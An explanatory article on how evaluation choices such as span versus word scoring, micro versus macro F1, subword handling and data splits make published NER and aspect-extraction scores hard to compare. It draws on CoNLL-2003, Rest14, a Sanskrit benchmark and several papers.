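# Why published NLP benchmark scores are hard to compare: evaluation choices and input truncation in named-entity recognition and aspect extraction

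## How named-entity and aspect extraction systems are scored

Named-entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, organisation and place. Aspect term extraction is the similar task of finding the words in a review that name the feature being judged, such as "battery life" in a laptop review. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) compare systems for the two tasks in much the same way. They run each system on a shared, hand-annotated test set and report an F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the system finds everything in the annotation and nothing else.

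In *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, Dukić and Šnajder (2024) list side by side results of 0.946, 0.941 and 0.932 from papers of 2021, 2022 and 2023 on CoNLL-2003, the standard English benchmark for NER. Each result is less than a point (0.01) from the next, and differences in scoring alone can produce a gap of that size. The system with 0.946 was trained on the validation data as well as the training data, and the code behind the 0.932 cut inputs off at 64 tokens. Dukić and Šnajder call a fair comparison "challenging" and complain that papers do not always explain properly how they arrived at their F1, which makes such differences hard for readers to spot.

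### Labels, spans and word pieces

The first sentence of the CoNLL-2003 training data is "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb." It is a running example in *Token classification*, a lesson in Hugging Face's online course. The sentence contains three names. "EU" is an organisation (ORG), while "German" and "British" are miscellaneous (MISC), a type that includes adjectives of nationality. Each name is a span, a run of consecutive words that form one unit. In *Span-Oriented Information Extraction*, Ding, Yankoski and Weninger (2024) write a span as a triple (b, e, c), where b is the position of its first word, e is the position of its last word, and c is its class. Counting from zero, the three names are (0, 0, ORG), (2, 2, MISC) and (6, 6, MISC).

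Sequence labelling is the most common way to get such triples from a model. The model labels every word, and a program then converts the labels into spans. In the BIO scheme, B marks the first word of a span, I marks any further word inside it, and O marks a word outside all spans. B and I labels also include the span's type, so "European Union" gets B-ORG and I-ORG. With four types, there are nine labels, two for each type plus O.

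| Word | EU | rejects | German | call | to | boycott | British | lamb | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | B-ORG | O | B-MISC | O | O | O | B-MISC | O | O |
| Word pieces | EU | rejects | German | call | to | boycott | British | la, ##mb | . |

To recover the spans, a program reads the labels from left to right. It opens a span at each B, extends it over the I labels of the same type that follow, and closes it at the first label that does not fit. Without B labels, two adjacent names of the same type would merge into one. The original CoNLL-2003 files use B only to separate such names and mark all other names with I throughout, while Hugging Face's copy has a B at the start of every name. Models can also produce sequences that the scheme does not allow, such as an I with no B before it, and scorers differ in how they handle these.

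In the last row of the table, the sentence's nine words have become twelve tokens. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, which cannot hold every word of a language, so a program called a tokenizer breaks rarer words into fragments that the vocabulary does hold, called word pieces or subword tokens. The tokenizer of BERT, a widely used language model, splits "lamb" into "la" and "##mb", where the hash signs show that the piece continues a word. It also adds a marker at each end of the sentence. The model makes a prediction for each of the twelve tokens, but the reference annotation has only nine labels.

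Leaving out the two markers is easy, but researchers also have to decide how to handle the second piece of "lamb". Dukić (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, describes two usual training methods, which are to copy the word's label to all of its pieces or to label only the first piece and ignore the rest. For scoring, a researcher can take the model's prediction on the first piece as its prediction for the whole word, which brings the number of predictions back to nine. The choice matters little for "lamb", which is not a name, but it matters more for unusual surnames and company names, which tokenizers tend to split.

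A generative language model can list the spans and their types as text instead of labeling each word, so the researcher must find those spans in the original sentence. Dukić and Šnajder asked their generative models for a fixed output format and matched the answers to the input words with a greedy search. If nothing in an answer matched the input, they scored it as if the model had predicted O for every word. This is a reasonable evaluation choice, but a looser matching program could give the same model a higher score.

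### Counting correct spans

Once there are two sets of spans, one from the system and one from the annotators, the scoring is a matter of counting. A predicted span is a true positive (TP) if the reference contains a span with the same start, the same end and the same type. A predicted span without such a counterpart is a false positive (FP). A reference span that the system failed to reproduce is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of predicted spans that are correct, and recall is the share of reference spans that the system found:

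precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so a system gains little by marking everything in sight, or by marking only the few names it is sure of. Since TP + FP is the number of predicted spans and TP + FN the number of reference spans, the formula reduces to

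F1 = 2TP / (predicted spans + reference spans).

This formula leaves out words that the system correctly labels O. Dukić explains that in most such tasks the majority of words lie outside any span, so rewarding correct O labels would make a model that predicts O nearly everywhere look strong. On the sentence about British lamb, a system that finds no names gets six of the nine word labels right, but its F1 is 0.

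In Hugging Face's example, a system finds "EU" and "British" but misses "German". Both of its predicted spans are correct and the reference contains three, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.80. The table compares this output with three other possible ones for the same sentence.

| System output | Predicted | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | Word labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses "German" | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 8 of 9 |
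| Labels "German" as a place | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 8 of 9 |
| Misses "German" and "British" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 7 of 9 |
| Misses "German", marks "British lamb" as one name | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 7 of 9 |

Missing "German" and labeling it a place each leave one word label wrong, but the wrong type lowers the score more because it adds a false positive to the false negative. The same is true of boundary errors. A system that extends "British" to "British lamb" scores 0.40, but it would have scored 0.50 if it had left the word unmarked. Exact matching therefore penalizes a near miss more than missing the entity entirely, and near misses are the cases whose scores change when a paper departs from exact matching.

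Longer names widen the gap between word-level accuracy and span-level scores. Dukić gives the example "Paul McCartney performed on the rooftop in United Kingdom with The Beatles", which has three reference names. A hypothetical model labels ten of the twelve words correctly, but its errors on "Kingdom" and "Beatles" each make a whole name wrong, so only "Paul McCartney" matches. Dukić counts four predicted spans, which gives F1 = 2 / 7, or 0.29. A scorer that treated the stray I-LOC on "Beatles" as a fifth span would give 0.25.

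### CoNLL-2003 and Rest14

CoNLL-2003 is the dataset from a 2003 NER competition, or "shared task", run by a conference on natural language learning. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes the data, which cover English and German. The English part consists of Reuters news stories, with the training and development sets from the end of August 1996 and the test set from December 1996. Annotators at the University of Antwerp marked the names by hand. The four types of name are person, organisation, location and miscellaneous, which covers names that do not fit the other three, such as "Italian" and "1000 Lakes Rally".

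The English training set has 946 articles and 203,621 tokens, the development set 216 articles and 51,362 tokens, and the test set 231 articles and 46,435 tokens. (Tokens here are words and punctuation marks, not word pieces.) The test set contains 5,648 names: 1,668 locations, 1,661 organisations, 1,617 persons and 702 miscellaneous names. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder give 3,684 sentences for the test set, while Hugging Face's copy has 3,453. The difference of 231 equals the number of test articles, and the training and development counts also differ by their number of articles, so the original figures probably include one boundary line per article. Leaving out these lines should not remove any names, but two papers can report different sentence counts for the same test set.

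The test set contains 5,648 names, so one point of F1 (0.01) corresponds to about 56 names if a system predicts about as many names as the reference contains. The gap between 0.946 and 0.941 is then about 28 names. In 2003 the best of sixteen systems scored 88.76 (papers often multiply F1 by 100). The organisers estimated a margin of ±0.7 for this score by drawing 250 random samples of sentences from the system's output, and they did not consider its lead over the runner-up, at 88.31, significant. Margins should be narrower for today's higher scores, but half a point is still a small difference on a test set of this size.

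Rest14 is the restaurant part of a 2014 SemEval competition, which Pontiki, Papageorgiou and colleagues organised and described in *SemEval-2014 Task 4* (2014). It has 3,041 training sentences containing 3,693 aspect terms, and 800 test sentences containing 1,134. Each term has one of four polarity labels: positive, negative, neutral or conflict. Conflict covers cases such as sushi that is "certainly not the best" but always fresh. The competition had no separate validation set, so later researchers make their own. Dukić and Šnajder, for example, set aside a random tenth of the training sentences.

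Plain aspect term extraction has only one type of span, and the task is to find every term, including those the reviewer expresses no opinion about. The team that won the restaurant part of the 2014 competition had an F1 of 84.01, ahead of another with 83.98. Getting one more term right would change the score by more than that difference. Other papers include the polarity in the label. In Dukić and Šnajder's version, a correctly located term with the wrong polarity is an error. An F1 "on Rest14" can therefore refer to either task, and the one that includes polarity is clearly harder.

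Exact-match scores also depend heavily on where the annotators drew term boundaries, a known problem in Rest14. Pontiki and colleagues report that annotators disagreed over phrases such as "selection of meats and seafoods", and that they settled such cases by treating the longest noun phrase as a single term. The word "large" belongs to the term in "large whole shrimp", where it may be part of the name of the dish, but not in "large portions". A system that gets this boundary wrong receives both a false positive and a false negative, even if it has otherwise found the right term.

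Two smaller details of Rest14 can affect the counts. First, the annotation gives each term's position in characters, not words, so anyone who wants BIO labels must split the sentences into words and match the terms to them. Dukić and Šnajder discarded 13 terms that did not fit their software's word boundaries. Second, the organisers' web page, *Task Description*, defines the output as a list of the distinct aspect terms in a sentence, but the data have a separate entry for every occurrence. If a reviewer mentions the food twice in a sentence, there is one item to find under the definition but two in the data.

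### The usual convention and the two scorers

NER systems have long been scored by exact match. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder counted a name as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and Tu and Lignos (2021), in *TMR*, describe the field's primary measure as exact-match F1, micro-averaged over mentions of all types. In micro-averaging, the scorer adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all types before computing F1, so a type with many names weighs more than a type with few. The alternative, macro F1, is the mean of the separate F1 scores of the types. Aspect extraction is scored similarly. The formula of Pontiki and colleagues pools the terms of all test sentences, and *A Survey on Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2022) calls exact match the widely adopted form of evaluation across the tasks of that field.

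Papers depart from this convention for both good and bad reasons. Ding and colleagues note that critics often find exact matching too strict, and that some evaluations accept any predicted span that overlaps a reference span of the same class. This nearly always raises the score, but it can be too lenient. For example, if the reference is "Tim Cook", the prediction "Cook sold his Texas" would count as correct.

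Few researchers write their own counting code. They use a scorer, a program that takes predictions and reference labels and returns the score. The older of the two common ones is Tjong Kim Sang's *conlleval* (2000), a Perl script begun in 1998 and used at the CoNLL competitions. It reads a text file with one word per line, where the last two columns hold the correct label and the predicted label. It reports scores for each type and overall.

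The newer scorer is Nakayama's *seqeval* (2018), a Python library. It takes one list of labels per sentence and returns precision, recall and F1 for each type and for all types together, as well as the accuracy of the word labels. Hugging Face's course teaches it as the traditional tool, and Dukić and Šnajder use it with micro F1, strict matching and the first piece of each word. Writing "we used seqeval" doesn't fully specify the scoring method, because the library has a default mode and a strict mode. An example in its documentation scores 1.00 in default mode and 0.00 in strict mode.

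Two evaluations on the same test set can diverge at any of these points:

- how the results for several types become one number;
- whether the scorer counts words, word pieces or whole spans;
- which pieces of a split word supply its prediction;
- what happens to label sequences that break the BIO rules;
- whether a partial match counts as correct;
- where the software cuts long inputs;
- which data the model trained on, and how much surrounding text it had at test time.

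## Micro and macro F1 in a Sanskrit benchmark

On a test set with several types of name, a system has a separate F1 for each type, and a paper usually wants one number for its results table. Let TP<sub>t</sub> be the number of correct spans of type t, pred<sub>t</sub> the number of spans the system predicted as t, and ref<sub>t</sub> the number in the reference. With n types, the formulas are:

F1<sub>t</sub> = 2TP<sub>t</sub> / (pred<sub>t</sub> + ref<sub>t</sub>)

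micro F1 = 2 × ΣTP<sub>t</sub> / (Σpred<sub>t</sub> + Σref<sub>t</sub>)

macro F1 = ΣF1<sub>t</sub> / n

Micro F1 is also an average of the per-type scores, but it weights each type by its share of all predicted and reference spans combined. Macro F1 gives each of the n types the same weight, 1/n.

Suppose a test set contains 900 names of people and 100 names of a rare type, such as ships. Two systems each predict the same number of names of each type as the reference contains, so precision equals recall.

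| System | F1 on persons | F1 on ships | Correct names | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 855 + 60 = 915 | 0.915 | 0.775 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.75 | 828 + 75 = 903 | 0.903 | 0.835 |

System B gets 15 more ships right than System A, but 27 fewer persons. Micro F1 counts every name once, so A wins by 12 names. In macro F1 a ship counts as much as nine persons, so B wins by six points. A paper that proposes either system can call it the better one by reporting only the score that favors it.

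The choice between micro and macro F1 matters less on CoNLL-2003. Three of its four entity types are almost equal in size, and under macro F1 a name of the smaller miscellaneous type counts about 2.4 times as much as a location. *A Finnish News Corpus for Named Entity Recognition* (2019) notes that the two averages are roughly the same when the types are roughly equal in size.

### The Padārtha benchmark

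*Padārtha* (Sarkar, Ray and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Sanskrit NER benchmark whose types differ far more in size. It uses the text of the Mahābhārata, an epic that doesn't fit well with types made for modern news. Garuḍa, for example, is a bird, a deity, somebody's son and the vehicle of the god Viṣṇu. The benchmark therefore takes most of its types from Nyāya-Vaiśeṣika, a classical Indian school of philosophy that systematically classified what exists. Its 18 fine types map onto five coarse ones similar to those of English benchmarks. It has no organisation type because the usual definition makes little sense for the epic.

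A doctoral researcher in Sanskrit assigned a fine type to each of about 12,600 entries in a 1904 index of the epic's names. An earlier corpus already linked these entries to the places where the names occur, so the team could copy the labels to 108,335 mentions in 73,632 verses. The researcher then corrected a test set of 5,000 verses by hand, and a second Sanskrit scholar annotated 1,000 of them. The two agreed on 91% of the coarse labels and 80% of the fine ones. They often disagreed about where a name begins and ends, and comparing their spans gave an F1 of 0.811.

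| Coarse type | Fine types | Test mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (gods, sages, humans, animals and other beings) | 7 | 16,427 | 76.4% |
| Group | 1 | 2,097 | 9.8% |
| Location | 4 | 1,919 | 8.9% |
| Miscellaneous (artifacts and texts) | 5 | 960 | 4.5% |
| Time | 1 | 96 | 0.4% |

Under coarse macro F1, one mention of a time counts as much as 171 mentions of persons. The imbalance is greater among the fine types. The test set has 5 mentions of mythical vehicles, 10 of ordinary vehicles and other movable artifacts, and 11 of man-made structures. These three types make up about 0.1% of the test mentions but one sixth of the weight in fine macro F1.

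Sarkar and colleagues tested six models. The baseline is a conditional random field (CRF), an older statistical method that here uses only simple features of a word and its neighbors. They fine-tuned four models on the training verses: MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages; ByT5-Sanskrit, a text-generating model already trained on Sanskrit grammar tasks; and two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-12B. They also tested Qwen and Gemma "few-shot", meaning with five worked examples in the prompt and no further training. They tested Gemini 3 Flash, a closed commercial model, only few-shot. In the few-shot runs, the model first marked the names in a verse and then assigned each a type. The team converted all outputs to BIO labels and scored them with seqeval in strict mode.

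| Model | Coarse micro | Coarse macro | Fine micro | Fine macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 53.12 | 44.37 | 45.59 | 32.80 |
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 63.04 | **58.56** | 55.00 | **41.82** |
| ByT5-Sanskrit, fine-tuned | 62.60 | 54.63 | 50.73 | 34.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 63.83 | 48.63 | 55.92 | 41.77 |
| Gemma-4-12B, fine-tuned | 62.55 | 53.10 | 53.53 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, few-shot | 20.50 | 15.12 | 12.77 | 6.41 |
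| Gemma-4-12B, few-shot | 45.26 | 32.48 | 34.28 | 20.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, few-shot | **71.14** | 55.05 | **61.91** | 39.80 |

Gemini has the best micro F1 at both levels, leading the next model by 7.3 points on the coarse types and 6.0 on the fine ones, but MuRIL has the best macro F1 at both. The fine-tuned Qwen model also changes rank on the coarse types, from second by micro F1 to fifth by macro F1.

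Gemini's advantage comes largely from names that the fine-tuned models had not seen in training. The team chose test verses with rare names, and half of the test mentions have a form that does not occur in the training data. On these, Gemini's coarse recall is 67.2%, against 24.0% for MuRIL. The epic is publicly available, so Gemini may have seen it in pretraining, as Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge. But Gemini also marks many words that are not names. About half of its coarse errors are spans that do not touch any reference name, compared with a tenth of MuRIL's. These false positives hurt precision most in the small types, because a few hundred of them make little difference to a type with 16,427 reference names but a large one to a type with 96. Gemini's coarse precision is 66.34 when pooled over all types but only 47.66 as a mean over types, while MuRIL's falls only from 79.84 to 75.46.

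MuRIL's lead on the fine types is fragile, at only 0.05 points over Qwen and 2.0 points over Gemini. If a system predicts five mythical vehicles, each additional correct one raises that type's F1 by 0.2 and macro F1 by 0.2 / 18, or 1.1 points. Two more correct mentions could therefore close the gap between Gemini and MuRIL. MuRIL's 3.5-point lead on the coarse types is more reliable, since even the smallest coarse type has 96 mentions.

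Macro F1 also depends on how finely the annotators divide the types. The eight results drop by an average of 9.0 points in micro F1 and 13.8 in macro F1 from the coarse types to the fine ones. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the larger macro drop to sparse types and harder distinctions. The finer division also changes the weights in macro F1, with time falling from a fifth of the score to an eighteenth and the miscellaneous types rising from a fifth to five eighteenths. Micro F1 depends instead on which verses are in the test set. Humans account for 52% of the training mentions but only 31% of the test mentions, so a model's micro F1 here does not estimate its score on the whole epic.

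### Two formulas with the same name

"Macro F1" can itself mean two things. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. The first is the mean of the per-type F1 scores, as above. The second takes the mean of the precisions and the mean of the recalls, and then computes F1 from these two means:

F1 of means = 2 × mean precision × mean recall / (mean precision + mean recall)

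Their most drastic example has two classes, with 100 items in class a and 10,100 in class b. The classifier labels every item in class a correctly but also labels 10,000 items in class b as class a.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0196 |
| b | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| Mean | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.0196 |

The mean of the F1 scores is 0.0196, and the F1 of the means is 0.505. Only 200 of the 10,200 answers are correct, so the first number describes the classifier better. The second is higher because the high recall of one class makes up for the low recall of the other when the two are averaged, and the same happens with precision.

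Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of means is never lower than the mean of F1s and that the difference can approach 0.5. Their formula for the difference implies that the two are equal only if every type has the same ratio of precision to recall. In the example with persons and ships, precision equals recall for both types, so both formulas give the same macro F1. Real differences are usually much smaller than 0.5. In simulations with moderately uneven classes and classifiers better than chance, Opitz and Burst found differences of up to about two points (0.02), which is still more than the gaps between leading systems on CoNLL-2003.

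The Sanskrit results allow a check on real NER output because Sarkar and colleagues also report mean precision and mean recall. Their macro F1 scores do not equal the F1 of these means, so they must have used the first formula. With the second, MuRIL's fine score would be 43.87 instead of 41.82 and Gemini's 41.65 instead of 39.80, so MuRIL would stay ahead. But the fine-tuned ByT5 and Gemma models would change places, though the margins are tiny. ByT5 leads 34.37 to 34.23 under the first formula and trails 35.51 to 35.85 under the second.

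Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of per-class F1 scores and ask researchers to at least state which formula they use. Researchers still use both. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) averages the per-class scores, while *DROID* (2025), a paper on recognizing what users of a dialogue system want, computes F1 from macro precision and macro recall. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) reviewed 42 overview papers of recent SemEval classification competitions and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. In one competition, a team developed its system without knowing that the organisers computed macro F1 from macro precision and macro recall.

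### Which classes go into the average

A macro average also depends on what counts as a class. When the scorer works on word labels, the average may or may not include O. Arnold, Gers and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Named Entity Recognition in Idiosyncratic Domains*, built a system that finds names without assigning types, so its only labels are B, I and O. They average over all three in one evaluation to keep the large O class from skewing the result. *FBS* (2026) averages over four word labels, including O, for much the same reason.

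Macro averaging reduces the influence of O, but O still supplies a third or a quarter of the score, and it is usually the easiest label to get right. If a system has an F1 of 0.80 on B, 0.70 on I and 0.99 on O, its macro F1 is 0.83 with O and 0.75 without it. Arnold and colleagues' best model reaches a macro F1 of 93.0 on CoNLL-2003. This is not an average over the four types of name, although it looks like an ordinary NER score. Their F1 scores also match the F1 of mean precision and mean recall, so the number differs from the usual macro F1 in two ways.

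Including O in a micro average has a larger effect. Opitz shows that micro F1 over all classes equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label, because each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. The system that finds no names in the sentence about British lamb would therefore have a micro F1 of 0.67 over the word labels, instead of 0.

Papers sometimes leave out real types as well. In *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2020) describe a 2019 paper that used CoNLL04, a dataset of news sentences with four entity types. That paper dropped the type "Other" and used macro F1, but compared its results with micro F1 scores that included "Other". Taillé and colleagues call the comparison unfair, though they did not measure how much the switch between averages affected it. Macro F1 also depends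 on how a scorer treats types that never occur in the test set. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, defines it only over labels that occur. If a scorer instead gave absent types an F1 of 0, a perfect system would score 0.80 on a five-type scheme with one absent type.

When a task has only one type of span, micro and macro F1 are equal. The sums in the micro formula have one term each and n is 1, so both formulas give the plain span F1, as does the F1 of means. Aspect term extraction is such a task in its usual set-up, which *BERT Post-Training for Review Reading Comprehension and Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2019) follows, because the B and I labels carry no type. A system that predicts 1,100 terms on Rest14 and gets 950 of the 1,134 reference terms right has a micro and macro F1 of 2 × 950 / (1,100 + 1,134) = 0.85.

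A paper that reports a "macro F1" for plain aspect term extraction must therefore have averaged over something other than span types. It could have used the labels B and I (with or without O), individual sentences, several datasets, or polarity classes from a related task. These averages give different numbers, and a reader cannot tell which one was used unless the paper says so. If the labels include polarity, as in Dukić and Šnajder's version of Rest14, there are several span types again, and micro and macro F1 can differ.

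### Choosing between the averages

Researchers often justify their choice of micro or macro F1 by citing class imbalance. *Fine-Grained Named Entity Recognition using ELMo and Wikidata* (2019) uses micro F1 because of imbalance, while *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* uses macro F1 for the same reason. Imbalance makes the two averages differ, but which one is appropriate depends on what the reader wants to know.

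Micro F1 measures performance on names in the proportions found in the test set. It suits someone who will run the system on similar text and considers missing a person's name as serious as missing a ship's. Macro F1 measures performance on a typical type, and suits someone who needs every type to work or expects a different mix of types in practice. However, macro F1 still depends partly on the mix because, as Opitz points out, a type's precision falls when other types create more opportunities for false positives.

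Reporting both micro and macro F1 takes little effort and reveals changes that one average would hide. In Kumar's experiments on assigning topics to Reuters news stories, a new way of prompting the model raised macro F1 from 10.9 to 38.2 while micro F1 stayed nearly the same. *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021) found that some relation extraction models improved micro F1 but lowered macro F1. Four relations made up 80% of the test instances, and the models differed mostly on the others.

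Micro and macro F1 are enough when the same system leads on both by a clear margin and no type is so small that a few mentions decide the macro score. Otherwise, readers need the F1 and number of reference spans for each type. For the coarse Sanskrit types, a five-row table would let someone interested mainly in places, for example, choose directly between Gemini and MuRIL.

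## Scoring words, word pieces or whole spans

Suppose a text of 200 words contains ten names of three words each, such as "New York City", all of the same type. A system marks only the last two words of each name, here "York City". The reference labels for each name are B, I, I, and the system's labels are O, B, I. None of the ten predicted spans starts in the right place, so exact-match span F1 is 0.

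A scorer that counts words gives credit for the part of each name that the system found. The system marked 20 words, all of them parts of names, and the reference has 30 name words. If the scorer checks only whether a word belongs to a name of the right type, F1 is 2 × 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.80. If the B and I labels must also match, the second word of each name is wrong, because the system labels it B and the reference labels it I. Only the third words are then correct, and F1 drops to 2 × 10 / (20 + 30) = 0.40.

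The score rises again if the scorer also counts the 170 words outside the names, which the system correctly labels O.

| What the scorer counts | Correct | Predicted | Reference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole spans | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.00 |
| Name words, B and I must match | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Name words, B and I ignored | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0.80 |
| All words, B and I must match | 180 | 200 | 200 | 0.90 |
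| All words, B and I ignored | 190 | 200 | 200 | 0.95 |

The scores in the last two rows depend on how much text surrounds the names. In a 1,000-word text with the same ten names and the same errors, they would be 0.98 and 0.99, while the first three rows would not change. A system that marks nothing would score 0.85 on the short text and 0.97 on the long one.

Real datasets also differ in the share of words that belong to names. In *DeformAr*, a doctoral thesis comparing Arabic and English NER, Younes (2025) counts 16.9% of the words in CoNLL-2003 as parts of names, but only 11.0% in the Arabic dataset ANERcorp. Labeling every word O would therefore be correct for 83% of the English words and 89% of the Arabic ones. A score that includes correct O labels has a higher baseline in Arabic, although Younes's Arabic model is weaker than the English one.

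Averaging over labels gives still more scores for the ten names. F1 is 0 for the label B, 0.67 for I and 0.97 for O, so macro F1 is 0.33 without O and 0.55 with it. *An Emergency Medical Services Clinical Audit System driven by Named Entity Recognition* (2020) leaves out O and weights each remaining label by its frequency in the reference, which would give 0.44 if B and I are separate labels. The paper also scores whole spans. Its strict mode would give the system 0, while a mode that accepts any overlapping span of the right type would give it 1.00.

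### Why word-level scores are not always higher

The 0.40 in the example also depends on which end of the name the system cuts off. If it marked "New York" instead of "York City", its labels would be B, I, O. Two of the three would match the reference, so word-level F1 would be 0.80 even when B and I count as different labels, while span F1 would still be 0. The word-level score also depends on the labeling scheme. In the original CoNLL-2003 files, where most names have I labels throughout, "New York City" is I, I, I and "York City" is O, I, I, which again gives 0.80. Converting the files from one scheme to the other changes the word-level score of the same output, but not its exact-match span score.

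Younes notes that researchers often call word-level evaluation "relaxed". That fits the ten names, but word-level scores can also be lower than span scores. Weld, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models*, give an example from slot filling, the task of finding the details in a user's request that a voice assistant needs. In "find recent comedies by james cameron", the reference marks "recent" as a date, "comedies" as a genre and "james cameron" as a director. Suppose a system finds the first two but marks only "cameron" as the director. Two of its three spans are correct, so span F1 is 0.67. Word-level F1 is 0.86 if B and I are ignored, but 0.57 if they must match.

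In the stricter version, the boundary error makes both words of the director's name wrong. Word-level scoring gives a two-word name twice the weight of a one-word name, so an error in a long name lowers the score more. If a system finds nine one-word names and misses a tenth name of six words, its span F1 is 18 / 19, or 0.95, but its word-level F1 is 18 / 24, or 0.75, whether or not B and I must match.

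Word-level scores are higher than span scores when a system finds most of each name but gets the boundaries wrong, and lower when its errors fall mainly on long names. A reader can't convert a word-level score to a span score without knowing what kinds of errors the system made.

### Mixed scores in the literature

Weld and colleagues report that most of the slot-filling papers in their survey use micro F1 over spans and leave out the O label. They also define a token-based F1, which treats B-MISC and I-MISC as different labels, but in that part of the survey they name only one paper that uses it, a 2019 paper by Li and colleagues. They also name a 2011 paper by Yu and colleagues that reports the share of correctly labeled slots.

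The survey's main results table has a single column for slot F1, with results mostly taken from the original papers. For a second table, Weld and colleagues re-ran five models and checked that span-based F1 was calculated consistently. On ATIS, a dataset of questions about air travel, three of the models scored 1.7 to 2.8 points below their published results, a fourth lost about half a point, and the fifth hardly changed. Weld and colleagues also fixed training at ten passes through the data, which could explain the drops by itself, so the re-runs don't show that the original papers calculated F1 differently.

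Different units can also appear within a single table. In *SciBERT*, Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained a version of BERT on scientific papers and compared it with the original on several tasks. One task, PICO extraction, involves finding the phrases in a clinical trial report that describe its participants, interventions, comparisons and outcomes. Like NER, it is a sequence labeling task, but the two tasks are scored in different units.

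| Task | Results in the average | Score | Mean gain over BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NER | 4 | Macro F1 over spans | 2.1 |
| PICO extraction | 1 | Macro F1 over tokens | 0.8 |
| Relation classification on ChemProt | 1 | Micro F1 | 4.5 |
| Other relation and text classification | 4 | Macro F1 over sentences | 2.3 |
| Dependency parsing | 1 | Labeled attachment score | 0.1 |

The gains in the last column come from the paper's fine-tuned results for both models. Beltagy and colleagues state the type of score in the table's caption and explain that they followed earlier work on each dataset. This makes sense for comparing SciBERT with earlier systems on one dataset at a time. But the table also averages all eleven results, giving 79.27 for SciBERT and 77.16 for BERT.

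SciBERT beats BERT on all eleven datasets, and each comparison uses the same score for both models. The average lead of 2.11 points is harder to interpret. A point of token-level F1 on PICO is not the same amount of improvement as a point of span F1 on NER, and a parsing score does not measure extraction at all. Two classification datasets, ACL-ARC and ChemProt, account for half of the total gain. Comparing the average with one from another paper that scored PICO by spans would also tell us little.

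Even one row can contain two types of average. On BC5CDR, a biomedical NER dataset, SciBERT scores 90.01 and the best earlier system 88.85. The paper on the earlier system did not give an overall score, so Beltagy and colleagues calculated one by weighting each class's score by its number of examples. They describe their own NER scores as macro F1, which weights the classes equally. SciBERT's lead of 1.16 points could be larger or smaller if both scores used the same type of average.

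### The same models scored at both levels

Younes tested AraBERT, an Arabic counterpart of BERT, on ANERcorp and BERT on CoNLL-2003, and scored each model on both word labels and spans. Younes used macro F1 for the labels, because micro F1 over all labels would equal accuracy, and micro F1 for the spans. The difference between a model's two scores therefore combines the effect of changing the unit with the effect of changing the average.

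| Score | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Word labels, macro F1 with O | 0.8205 | 0.9047 |
| Spans, micro F1 | 0.8327 | 0.9125 |
| Word labels, macro F1 without O (calculated) | about 0.80 | about 0.89 |
| Spans, macro F1 (calculated) | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The last two rows give a fairer comparison. Younes's per-label results for English are consistent with an average over nine labels, including O. If O has an F1 close to 1, removing it lowers the average by about two points for Arabic and one for English. For the spans, the macro score is the mean of the F1 scores Younes gives for the four types of name. With these changes, the two levels differ by about half a point or less in both languages.

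This is far from the gap between 0.00 and 0.80 for the ten names. The invented system makes the same boundary error on every name, while real systems also miss names entirely, confuse their types and get many one-word names right. The comparison is rough, because the macro score for labels weights B and I equally even when one is much rarer. But it suggests that for a standard model on these two datasets, the choice of average and the treatment of O can matter as much as the choice between words and spans.

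The scoring method can also change how large an experimental effect looks. To test whether the English model did better only because CoNLL-2003 is larger than ANERcorp, Younes repeated the experiment on a reduced version of CoNLL-2003. Macro F1 over labels fell by 1.4 points, from 0.9047 to 0.8903. Micro F1 over spans fell by less than 0.2 points, to 0.911. Someone who saw only the macro F1 scores would attribute more of the gap between the languages to dataset size. Part of the difference between the two drops probably comes from macro averaging, which gives rare labels more weight.

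### When to score words

Word-level scores help show what a model gets wrong. On Arabic miscellaneous names, AraBERT has a span F1 of 0.67, but only the label scores show where the errors are. The model finds 68% of the words that begin such a name but only 41% of those that continue one, so longer names are a particular problem. Younes reports both levels for this kind of analysis.

A word-level score can also be a reasonable main result if the exact boundaries are partly arbitrary. This is plausible for PICO extraction, where a description of the participants might be "adults over 60 with type 2 diabetes who had not taken insulin". A system that leaves out the last five words has still found much of the relevant information, but exact matching counts the full description as missed and the shorter one as a false positive. Human annotators also have trouble with boundaries, as the disagreements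 over Sanskrit names and restaurant dishes show.

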